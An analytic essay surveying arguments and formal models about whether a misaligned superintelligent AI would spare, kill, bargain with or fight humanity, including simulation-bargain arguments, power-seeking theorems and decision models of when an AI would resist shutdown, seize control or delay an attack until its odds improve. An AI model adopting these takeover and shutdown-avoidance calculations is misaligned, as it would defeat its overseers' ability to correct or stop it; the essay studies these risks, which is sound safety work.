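If the AI sees a 1% chance of needing people, keeping them for that reason saves resources on average only if recreating them would take more than 100 times as much as keeping them. That may be true for an early AI that can't create a human being. But recreating people takes fewer resources as the AI's abilities improve and its records accumulate. An AI with everyone's genome and detailed brain scans might lose very little by letting the originals die.

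Even an AI that wanted living people wouldn't need eight billion of them. One critic of the appeal observed that conserving three-toed sloths takes a few thousand animals, not a billion. A population that shrinks to N breeding individuals for one generation keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of its genetic diversity by the standard measure, so 1,000 people would preserve 99.95% of it. They would not preserve most rare genetic variants or most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. An AI interested in cities or stock markets would need even more people, at least until it had recorded what it wanted to know.

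The critic thought a space habitat would be the natural place for such a population, since the AI could cut off life support if the occupants caused trouble. Another reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* worried that the letter might persuade an AI to keep people alive without giving it any reason to make their lives worth living.

The argument also assumes that the AI is curious. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares describe curiosity as an emotion that serves a useful purpose in humans, and they think an AI could achieve that purpose without the emotion. It could estimate the value of a piece of information and look for it only when that value justified the time and resources needed. Such an AI would study people only while it was learning something useful, which might not be long.

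Miller's letter is one of a few written to future AIs. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) is addressed mainly to an unfriendly AI, and aims to convince even an AI that wants only paperclips that preserving people serves its own interests. A later letter, *Epistle to the Successor*, is meant to reach AI systems before they have the power to replace humanity. It concedes that such systems will probably already know its arguments and may be able to refute them. A letter can help an AI that has overlooked a good reason, but it can't make a weak reason stronger unless the letter is itself evidence of what people would do. The best-developed argument about simulations depends on a letter that provides such evidence.

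### The simulation bargain

An AI that takes over the world can't be certain that the world is real. Matolcsi traces the idea of using this uncertainty to protect people to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The idea later appeared in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture", and Matolcsi developed it into a detailed plan in which humans who succeed at alignment protect humans who fail.

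Suppose people build an aligned superintelligence and eventually control a large part of the universe. They use a little of their wealth to simulate many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, they watch what it does. If it leaves people free on their own Earth and permanently alters its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before making the commitment, the simulators stop it and offer it at most a server to run on.

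A misaligned AI in the real world would know that it might be in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability that it is, G the reward for sparing people and L the loss from sparing them if the world is real. The AI does better by sparing people if:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

With a reward of ten planets and a loss of one, the AI should spare people if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. It doesn't have to care about people for this to work. A paperclip maximiser would accept the deal because it would expect to get more paperclips.

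The simulators could raise p by running more simulations. If a fraction q of civilisations like ours succeed at alignment and each runs N simulations, while the rest lose control to a misaligned AI, then:

p = qN ÷ (qN + 1 − q)

Putting this into the first condition gives:

q × N × G > (1 − q) × L

So the number of simulations matters only as part of N × G, the total number of planets that each successful civilisation is prepared to give. If 1% of civilisations succeed and the AI loses one planet by sparing Earth, the total has to be more than 99 planets. Ten simulations with a reward of ten planets each would just be enough. A delay would require a far larger reward, because the AI would lose whole galaxies. Matolcsi thinks enough people would care about saving their families for simulators to offer one part in ten million of their resources, which is ten times his upper limit for what the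 AI would lose from a year's delay.

Soares, whose objections Matolcsi quotes and answers, doubts that q is large enough. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may just be unsure of an outcome that is already close to settled, so it doesn't follow that 20% of civilisations in our position succeed. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, q is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³, and the total payment would have to exceed 10²² planets. Matolcsi answers that the relevant civilisations don't have to share our history up to today. They could have diverged from ours 200 years ago, when much less was settled, as long as they were similar enough to think of the same plan.

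A harder problem is that other simulators might want something else. Soares sees no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for achieving its own goals. In Miller and Turchin's *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, the simulator is itself a paperclip maximiser that wants to learn what kinds of superintelligence biological species tend to create, so that it will know what to expect when it meets such superintelligences. It would gain nothing by rewarding mercy. If simulators who reward ruthlessness are as likely and as generous as those who reward kindness, the two incentives cancel out and G is zero.

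Matolcsi thinks successful humans are among the most plausible simulators of a world like ours, because they have an obvious reason to be interested in it. He wrote his post partly as evidence for this, and says he would put a lot of his own resources into the plan if he lived to see such a future. One person's promise is weak evidence, but it is still some evidence when the alternatives are pure speculation.

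Another difficulty is that the AI must bind itself while it is still too limited to tell a simulation from reality, and an AI that expects to become more intelligent has an obvious reason to wait. The plan therefore counts any delay for testing as a refusal. But to bind its future versions reliably, the AI would have to solve a form of the alignment problem, which it might not be able to do at that stage. It might also dismiss the whole argument, as many shrewd people would.

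The bargain offers little protection during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward for each person it killed, but an AI in the real world stands to gain most of the universe by moving first. Losing a few planets from its reward wouldn't stop it from using nuclear weapons if they made it even slightly more likely to win.

### Distant and stronger agents

A related argument replaces the simulators with other civilisations. In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021), Turchin compares the universe to a family in which parents care for children who later care for children of their own. He expects distant minds to recognise cooperation as the best policy when they eventually meet. He also expects them to judge an AI from Earth by its past behaviour, so an AI that had wiped out its makers would look like a bad partner.

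For this to work, the other minds would have to find out how the AI treated people, but the AI would control all the records and might have millions of years to falsify them. The other minds would also have to find that treatment informative. Powerful aliens would mainly want to know how the AI behaves toward equals, and they might learn little about that from how it treated a species that couldn't resist.

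Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, if such beings exist. He has suggested that people have reason to build AI that would respect the host's norms. An AI that took this idea seriously might hesitate before destroying a civilisation. But nobody knows what the norms are, and they might not protect species like ours.

Some versions do not require the parties to meet. In acausal trade, two parties that can never communicate each do something the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same. Christiano also mentions a variant called evidential cooperation in large worlds. An AI that believes many similar agents exist elsewhere treats its own choice as evidence of theirs, so if it gives up a little to help others, it can expect more help with its own goals. He thinks this is enough to make an AI care a tiny amount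 about whatever matters greatly to any evolved civilisation. Soares replied that the idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely. The idea would influence only an AI that accepted this way of making decisions.

Soares finds ordinary trade more believable. An AI might scan people's brains and keep the scans in case it later met aliens willing to trade for them. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as software might use around a trillionth of an AI's resources, and that preserving the planet would probably use less than a billionth.

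But a buyer might not want people to be free or even awake. One of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that some aliens might prefer a perfect frozen copy to a population that had spent millions of years in a shelter, and others might want something like a zoo. A stored scan could be sold to any of them, so an AI that didn't know who its customers would be might do best to scan everyone and let their bodies die. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death. He expects most buyers who care about humans to care about what humans want, and keeping people physically alive would add little to the price.

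### Estimates of how many people would survive

Several writers have put numbers on these arguments. Miller, in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, gives humanity a 10% to 40% chance of survival and says humanity's best hope is that even a misaligned AI might see a practical benefit in preserving people. The other estimates in the table assume that an AI takeover has happened.

| Source | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
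|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Chance that billions die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Chance of extinction | About 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Expected share of people who die | About 50% |
| Levin, 2026 | Expected share of people who die | About 89% |

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. That gives 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and suffices. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people and 5% for killing during the takeover, which brings the total chance of extinction to about 25%. If people don't go extinct, he expects about 35% of them to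 die, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

The 85% matters most, and much of it comes from trade with beings nobody has observed. In later comments, Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would care enough by themselves at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would provide enough incentive at about 75%, assuming that the AI took such trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Someone who accepted the 35% but gave no weight to trade would get 0.35 × 0.80 = 28% instead of nearly 70%. Someone who put the chance of any small motive at no more than 15% would get at most 12%.

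Levin expects an AI takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and he compares it to an airliner accident. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but those that do kill people often kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill about half the passengers. Hospitals, armies and power grids likewise keep losses low until they fail, and then losses rise suddenly. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against distant galaxies, because current systems that defy people are often confused or irrational when they do so. If he is right, most arguments that an AI would spare people because it would take few resources are much weaker, since they assume the AI acts consistently on very small preferences.

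His overall forecast, which doesn't assume a takeover, gives a 29% chance of extinction or a few survivors in a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. His 89% follows from these numbers if every takeover leads to one of the first two outcomes and the second kills half of all people on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89. On that reading, he sees almost no chance of a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive, an outcome Christiano and Greenblatt consider quite likely.

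The estimates also depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt counts people as survivors if an AI destroys their bodies and runs them as software, provided they would accept this on reflection, but as dead if it rewires their brains so thoroughly that they become very different people. One reader objected that most people, given their current beliefs, would consider becoming software closer to death than survival.

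None of these figures comes from data on anything like an AI takeover, so they are best read as what each writer finds plausible. They can change quickly. In the 2023 discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. After a little more thought he said about a third, and he later edited his comment to suggest 20%. He describes his 2025 notes as low-effort. He also doesn't think people's decisions should depend much on whether the expected share of deaths is 25% or 90%, because people would lose control of their future either way.

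## A mathematical model of an agent indifferent to where people live

An AI with no concern for people, no curiosity about them and no worry about simulators might still leave them alone if it had no use for what they live on. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) try to work out when it would, using a mathematical model of an agent acting in a universe that includes a region where people live. They admit that the theorems are easy to prove and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. But they state the model's assumptions exactly, so a reader can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

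### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into n regions and time into steps. Each region is always in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's present state together determine its next state:

next state of region i = Tᵢ(action in region i, present state of region i)

The agent also holds resources, which can include energy, materials, machines and technical knowledge. At each step it divides some of them among the regions, and the resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. It may lose those resources, get them back or gain new ones from the region. Doing nothing is always possible and needs no resources. The model can represent a distant star as a region where no action has any effect until the agent has acquired and spent the resources needed to get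 there.

A strategy sets out all the agent's actions and allocations up to a final step. It is feasible if the agent has the resources it needs at every step. The agent's utility function gives each region's final state a score and adds up the scores:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest total. Only the final state counts, so it is indifferent to delay and to what happens along the way.

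An agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ(s) = Uᵢ(s′) for every pair of states s and s′. If people live in region h and the agent is indifferent to h, the agent assigns the same utility to a thriving city there as to bare rock. The agent acts in h only to get resources for use elsewhere.

A null action is one that yields no new resources. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that gives back all the resources it uses and yields some new ones. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return more. Their formal definition is stricter than this example because every step has to give back what it used, so a war that used up missiles would not qualify even if it won a lot of land.

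### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i and has an optimal strategy b. Suppose there is a cheap lunch in i that needs only resources b leaves idle. Then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in i. To prove this, suppose b takes nothing from i, and replace its actions there with the cheap lunch. Nothing changes in the other regions, and the agent doesn't care what changes in i, so:

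U(b with the lunch) = U(b)

The new strategy is therefore optimal too. This result is weak because leaving the region alone may be just as good. But a free lunch is compatible with any strategy, so knowing what the agent wants in other regions is not enough to rule out interference.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the agent is certain to interfere. Let u be the highest score it can reach in the other regions without resources from i. Suppose that a cheap lunch in i would supply the resources for a plan b in the other regions, and that b scores higher:

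U(b) > u

Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in i. In the proof, region i adds the same constant k to the score whatever happens there, so the agent gets U(b) + k with the lunch and at most u + k without it.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. Let Δ be the difference between its scores for the best and worst states of i. Every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in i if:

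U(b) > u + Δ

The proof uses the case least favourable to interference, in which plan b leaves i in the state the agent likes least and the best alternative leaves i in the state the agent likes most. By choosing b, the agent loses Δ on i's state but gains more than Δ elsewhere. Slight concern of this kind has a fixed value, like the shopper's five-cent apples, so a large enough gain always outweighs it.

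All three theorems show only that the agent takes a non-null action, which could be buying grain from farmers or seizing the farm. They don't show how much the agent takes or whether anyone survives. The paper uses an example to address those questions.

### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. At every step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s multiplied by a weight.

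Suppose regions a and h each contain four 0s. Region a has a weight of 1, and region h, where people live, has a weight of 0. If the agent burns all of h, it has four units of energy and can turn all four bits in a into 1s, for a score of 4. If it leaves h alone, it has to burn two bits in a to get the energy to set the other two, so it scores 2. Theorem 2 applies, with U(b) = 4 and u = 2. If the agent also lost c points for disturbing h at all, it would still burn h for any c below 2, because 4 − c would be greater than 2.

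Under the original rules, burning h takes no energy. If people resist, taking h will use up some of the energy it yields. If E units are left over, the agent can end with (4 + E) ÷ 2 ones in region a, rounded down, because it can burn every bit in a that it doesn't set to 1 for energy. An agent with no stored energy might have to use energy before it gets any from h, and it could get that energy only by burning its own bits in a.

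| Energy cost of taking h | 1s in region a if h's yield covers the cost | 1s in region a if the agent pays in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

Leaving h alone gives the agent two 1s. If taking h uses up 2 units of the resources it yields, the agent ends with three 1s, so it still takes h. If taking h uses up 3 or 4 units, the agent ends with two 1s and gains nothing. Three units are enough to remove the gain because the agent can't set half a bit. If the agent has to supply the resources in advance, 2 units are enough to remove the gain, and any more leave it worse off than if it had left h alone. People are therefore safer from an agent that has to fight with its own reserves, as a new AI might, than from one that can use what it captures.

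We can also use the example to test the argument that space is abundant, by adding a region c that stands for empty space and contains 1,000 bits the agent doesn't value. The agent can now burn four bits in c and fill region a without touching h. Theorem 2 no longer applies, because burning h can't improve the score. Burning h would be equally good, so the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties, and any risk in attacking h would lead it to leave h alone. But if region a contains 2,000 zeros instead of four, the agent can use all the energy it can find. It ends with 1,500 ones if it uses the energy from c and 1,502 if it also burns h, so it burns h, even though c holds 250 times as much energy. Abundant space therefore protects people only if the agent runs out of uses for energy.

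Giving h a positive weight doesn't make the agent leave h alone either. In the original example with eight 0s, the agent can end with at most four 1s. If h has a weight of 0.5, the agent burns h and puts the 1s in a, where they count for more. If h has a weight of 2, the agent burns a and fills h with 1s. People who liked their region as it was, or who wanted 0101, would be disappointed in both cases.

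### When the agent would trade or withdraw

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expected AI to be peaceful. J. Storrs Hall had argued that a powerful AI would behave ethically to gain from trade, and Mark Waser that almost any intelligent agent would make cooperation one of its goals. In the model, the agent trades only while it gains more from trading than from taking. A deal with people worth two units of energy would leave the four-bit agent with three 1s. The agent would accept the deal if force used three or more units, but would burn h if force used none. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore agree with Waser about machines that are not much stronger than humanity as a whole, but disagree about a machine with a decisive strategic advantage.

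According to the paper, the agent would leave a region alone only if extracting the region's resources takes more resources than it yields, or if the agent values the region in the way people do. The authors find the first condition implausible for a place as rich in energy as Earth. They reply to Tipler that an AI can use both Earth's energy and what it finds in space, an argument Soares repeated in 2023. The version of the model with 1,000 bits in space supports them when the agent's goals are insatiable. It also adds a third condition for leaving the region alone, that the agent has all the resources it can use.

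### How much depends on the assumptions

The agent in the model always finds the best strategy, which requires knowing nearly everything about its universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could do this, but they argue that a powerful system that only approximates the ideal would still strip a region of resources if it could work out how. This is reasonable for a superintelligence with a simple opportunity to do so, but the model can't show how capable a limited system would have to be to behave this way.

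The model also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain. In the four-bit example, suppose instead that an attempt to take h succeeds with probability p, and that if it fails, people switch the agent off and it ends with no 1s. The attempt then has an expected score of 4p, while leaving h alone scores 2, so the agent does better by trying only if p is above 1/2. Assuming certainty therefore removes the main restraint on a weak AI, which is the risk of failure.

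The independence of regions matters even more. A region's next state depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there, so nobody in h can damage anything in a. People can destroy resources that the agent sends into their region, but they can't bomb a data centre anywhere else. The agent itself stands outside the universe, so the model can't easily represent its destruction. All of this makes taking h look safer than it would be. But independence also skews the model in the opposite direction, because it excludes accidental harm. Waste heat from factories in one region can't warm the next, so the model leaves out one of the likelier ways for an indifferent AI to hurt people.

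People in region h can react to the agent, but only by a fixed rule that the agent already knows. They can't make a threat, anticipate an attack or build a rival AI. Models with an opponent who responds strategically can lead to quite different behaviour, including a settlement. But adding more agents doesn't necessarily help people. *Toy model*, a blog post about several robots in a grid world, gives two human-like overseers remote controls that can switch the robots off or change their goals. Robots with very different goals would all want those controls, if only to ensure their own survival. Even a robot whose only goal is to keep the overseers alive might kill one to protect the other. The post argues for these outcomes informally and says that negotiation between the robots would be hard to model.

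The agent's goals also stay the same throughout. Omohundro and Bostrom expected an AI to protect its goals from change, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. An agent whose goals drifted might give up halfway through a long plan to strip a region, or start one that its original goals gave it no reason to pursue.

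### Would most goals lead to power-seeking?

The region model shows what an agent with a given utility function would do. It doesn't show which utility functions are likely, and an AI might not be indifferent to people at all. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, took on part of this problem by asking what is best for most goals. In their model an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

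power of s = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward in the current state s, and V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction keeps the result finite when the agent is very patient. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that people have switched off for good has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

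The original paper defines "most goals" by taking a reward function and shuffling its values among the states in every possible way. Its small example has four states in which the agent can stay forever, and one of them is being switched off. That state gets the highest of the four rewards in only a quarter of the shuffles. So in at least three-quarters of them, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward does best by avoiding shutdown. The original paper proved this for at least half. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the figure to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), where they also suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

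Avoiding shutdown is very different from taking over the planet. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power, in their sense, takes power away from other agents. They also point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers don't choose reward functions at random.

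The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised both models in detail. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he mainly objects that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

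He finds the first two theorems of the region model plausible but unsurprising. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. This is fair, but the theorems don't need to be surprising to answer arguments like Tipler's.

Thorstad's better point is that designers could give the human region of the Bit Universe a large weight, and resources would then flow into it. The case with a weight of 2 shows why this might not be enough, since the weight determines how much the agent cares about h, not what it wants h to look like. His objection would succeed if designers could also correctly specify what the agent wants h to look like, and nothing in the model shows that they can't.

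He also suggests two simple safeguards. In the first, the agent estimates the probability γ (not the discount factor) that people would judge an action morally non-catastrophic, and multiplies the action's value by γ or γ². In the four-bit example, burning h is worth 4 and leaving it alone is worth 2. If γ is 0.4 for burning and 1 for leaving, the value of burning falls to 1.6 and the agent leaves h alone. But if burning h were worth 1,000, the agent would do it whenever γ was above 0.002, or above about 0.045 if it used γ². The second safeguard is to ignore every action whose γ falls below some threshold. This avoids the problem because the rule applies however large the gain, but it depends on the agent estimating γ honestly and on developers being able to make the rule last.

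Thorstad objects to the shuffling argument because we learn little about any actual agent by shuffling its goals. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values would make a crime the best choice, but that hardly makes him likely to commit one. Thorstad also describes a variant that replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents would go there, which gives people an easy way to make them harmless. If a clever agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. I see no easy way for the counting argument alone to escape this dilemma. To predict what an AI will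 do, we have to know which differences between outcomes its training has taught it to care about.

Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), adds that language models already understand a good deal of morality. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a more capable system would know what people object to, but much weaker evidence about how it would act once people could no longer stop it.

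### Random goals and near-absolute power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He finds that such an agent would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources. He notes that being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail.

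Gallow also objects that the region model leaves out desires about the agent's own actions. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take humanity apart. A utility function that scores only the final state of each region cannot represent that preference.

Gallow shows that, for any two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. The agent may still have a strong tendency towards a particular first step. If eight out of ten possible plans begin with building a factory, and each plan is equally likely to be the best, the agent has an 80% chance of starting with the factory. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow agreed that an early step that opens up more plans has this advantage. But such a step also leaves more to chance, which counts against it, and he didn't know which effect would be larger.

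*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the original claim. Tarsney thinks the region model depends too heavily on its particular rules to support a general conclusion, so he uses ordinary decision trees and measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. If one position's range includes all of another's and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger range. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

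Most real choices trade one kind of power for another, and then no ranking of the options holds for every goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes has a probability of 1 of getting one of them with the veto and 11/12 with the boost. An agent that is happy with only one outcome has a probability of 1/9 of getting it with the veto and 1/4 with the boost. Nobody can predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

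The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of taking almost complete control, unless its prospects are already excellent or it would have to give up a great deal to try. The region model is also most believable in this case, since people who can't resist effectively are much like people who can't respond at all.

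Even then, an agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom has absolute power over the toppings, but only because the others will defer. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can get its way only if the others can't stop it. Tarsney's results predict much less in a world where governments and several AI systems can block one another. The region model can't represent their bargaining because it contains only one agent that makes choices.

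## When an AI would fight, submit or strike a bargain

Unlike the people in the Bit Universe, real people can threaten an AI. They can switch it off, and a frightened government might bomb the data centres it runs on. Economists and political scientists have long studied opponents who can hurt each other, mainly to explain why wars happen, and several writers have applied their models to AI. In these models, an AI's choice depends both on its odds of winning and on whether it can trust people to keep a promise.

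### Submitting or seizing control

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that must either accept human control or seize control itself. The AI receives a reward r in every time step that it runs. While people control it, there is a probability p in each step that they will shut it down for good, after which it receives nothing. Seizing control ends this risk but carries a one-time penalty C.

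Let V be the value of submitting. The AI earns r now and has a probability of 1 − p of still running in the next step, when it will face exactly the same prospects. If γ is its discount factor, then:

V = r + γ(1 − p)V

Solving for V gives:

value of submitting = r ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

An AI that seizes control spends the first step doing so and earns nothing in it. From the next step on, it earns r for ever:

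value of seizing control = −C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, submitting is worth r ÷ 0.0199, or about 50r, and seizing control is worth 99r − C. The AI therefore does better by seizing control if C is less than about 49r, or 49 steps' worth of reward. Saklakov works out every case in the table except the second.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of submitting | Value of seizing control, before costs | Highest cost worth paying |
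|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3r | 99r | 48.7r |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91.0r | 99r | 8.0r |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.3r | 9r | 3.7r |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.3r | 1r | None |

The very impatient AI in the last row wouldn't seize control even if it lost only one step's reward by doing so, because it values that reward more than the whole of its future. A patient AI is much more dangerous, but people can reduce the danger by making shutdown less likely. If they cut the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, the most reward the AI would give up, on top of the step it loses, falls from about 49 steps' worth to eight. If each step lasts a week, a 1% risk per step amounts to a 41% chance of shutdown within a year.

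Saklakov concludes that a capable AI with long-term goals will choose confrontation unless people align it well or impose extraordinary controls. The paper also holds that almost any goal would give an AI an incentive for confrontation, which goes further than the power-seeking theorems it relies on. It models an aligned AI as one with an enormous C, but doesn't show how to build one.

People in the model can also act first. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, and people know it, they won't trust the AI and will try to shut it down. Peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting and people can tell this. Saklakov points out that checking an AI's incentives may require more computation than anyone could carry out, so people might shut down an AI that had no wish to fight. Their nervousness would also make matters worse, because if p rose from 1% to 10%, submitting would be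 worth only 9r to the patient AI, and it would give up as much as 90r to escape.

### When an attempt can fail

Like the region model, Saklakov's assumes that every takeover succeeds. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds with probability s and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, an attempt is worth s × 99r − C. Even if it costs nothing, it beats submission only if:

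s > 50.25 ÷ 99 ≈ 51%

If the attempt costs 10r whether or not it succeeds, the AI needs a 61% chance of success.

How likely an AI must be to win before it would fight also depends on how people treat an AI that submits. If submitting carries a 0.1% risk of shutdown in each step, an attempt with no downside except possible failure needs a 92% chance of success. If the risk is 10%, a 9% chance is enough. An AI with a 20% chance of winning would therefore submit at the lower risk but fight at the higher one. This supports Shulman's advice to narrow the gap between cooperating and fighting.

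An AI that expects its odds to improve can also submit for now and attack later. Suppose its chance of success is 60% now and will be 95% in ten steps. If attacking involves no losses, an attack now is worth 0.6 × 99r, or about 59r, and submitting for ever is worth 50r. Submitting for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 86r, even allowing for the risk that people shut the AI down while it waits. Saklakov acknowledges that his result, that an AI should attack at once or never, holds only if the chance of success and the losses from attacking stay the same.

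Another limitation is the assumption that the AI can't ask for anything. A real AI could plausibly offer to work for people in return for a promise not to shut it down, and both sides might prefer that to a fight.

### Why a deal can beat a war

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard account of such deals in 1995, starting from the fact that war destroys things the two sides could have shared. If they agree on their chances of winning, there is always a way to divide what they are fighting over that both would prefer to war. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) surveys the research that followed.

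Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over resources worth 100, and the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 15. The winner takes everything, so each side can expect:

AI: 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45

people: 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25

The AI prefers any share above 45 to war. People prefer any share above 25, so they would let the AI have up to 75. Both sides are therefore better off with any split that gives the AI between 45 and 75. This range is 30 wide, the same as the two sides' combined losses from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A split of 60 to 40, which matches the odds of winning, is better for both than war whatever those losses are, so neither side needs to know how much the other would suffer, as long as they agree on the odds.

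Matthew Barnett thinks an AI would do better to gain power lawfully, and he expects misaligned AIs to compromise for similar reasons. People with conflicting goals mostly trade, negotiate or go to court, because violence is wasteful and often fails. If the same holds for AI, misalignment alone wouldn't lead to war, just as conflicting goals alone don't lead rival companies to war.

An AI with alien values might still see value in peace if people gave it computing power to use as it liked, and in the example they would rather hand over as much as 75 than fight. The reply that such an AI would see almost no value in peace is right if people offer it only continued work on tasks it doesn't care about. An AI able to out-plan a government could surely understand an offer, so the view that AI would be more like a hurricane than a rival, with nobody there to negotiate with, fits only an AI too strong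 for any offer to interest it.

A more serious difficulty is that the terms of a deal depend on the balance of power. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning all the resources in a war, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of only 1% of them, it could expect to gain 98% by fighting and would reject any deal that gave it less. Even if Barnett is right that this AI would compromise, people would keep at most 2% of the resources. How bad that would be depends on what the two sides were dividing. People could live very well on 2% of the Sun's output, but 2% of the world's farmland would feed very few of them.

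### Disagreement about who would win

The two sides may disagree on the odds. If the AI believes it has a 95% chance of winning, it expects 0.95 × 100 − 15 = 80 from a war. People who still put its chance at 60% will give it no more than 75, so no deal is possible. In general, the two sides can't agree if the gap between their estimates, in percentage points, is larger than the total cost of the war. Here the gap is 35 and the cost is 30. If the AI had put its chance at 85%, it would have settled for 70.

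The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (online 2025, print 2026) that large disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and they might fight mainly over networks and data, with weapons nobody had used before. Biological weapons might not harm an AI. People don't understand well how trained systems reach their decisions, and the systems sometimes behave unexpectedly in new settings.

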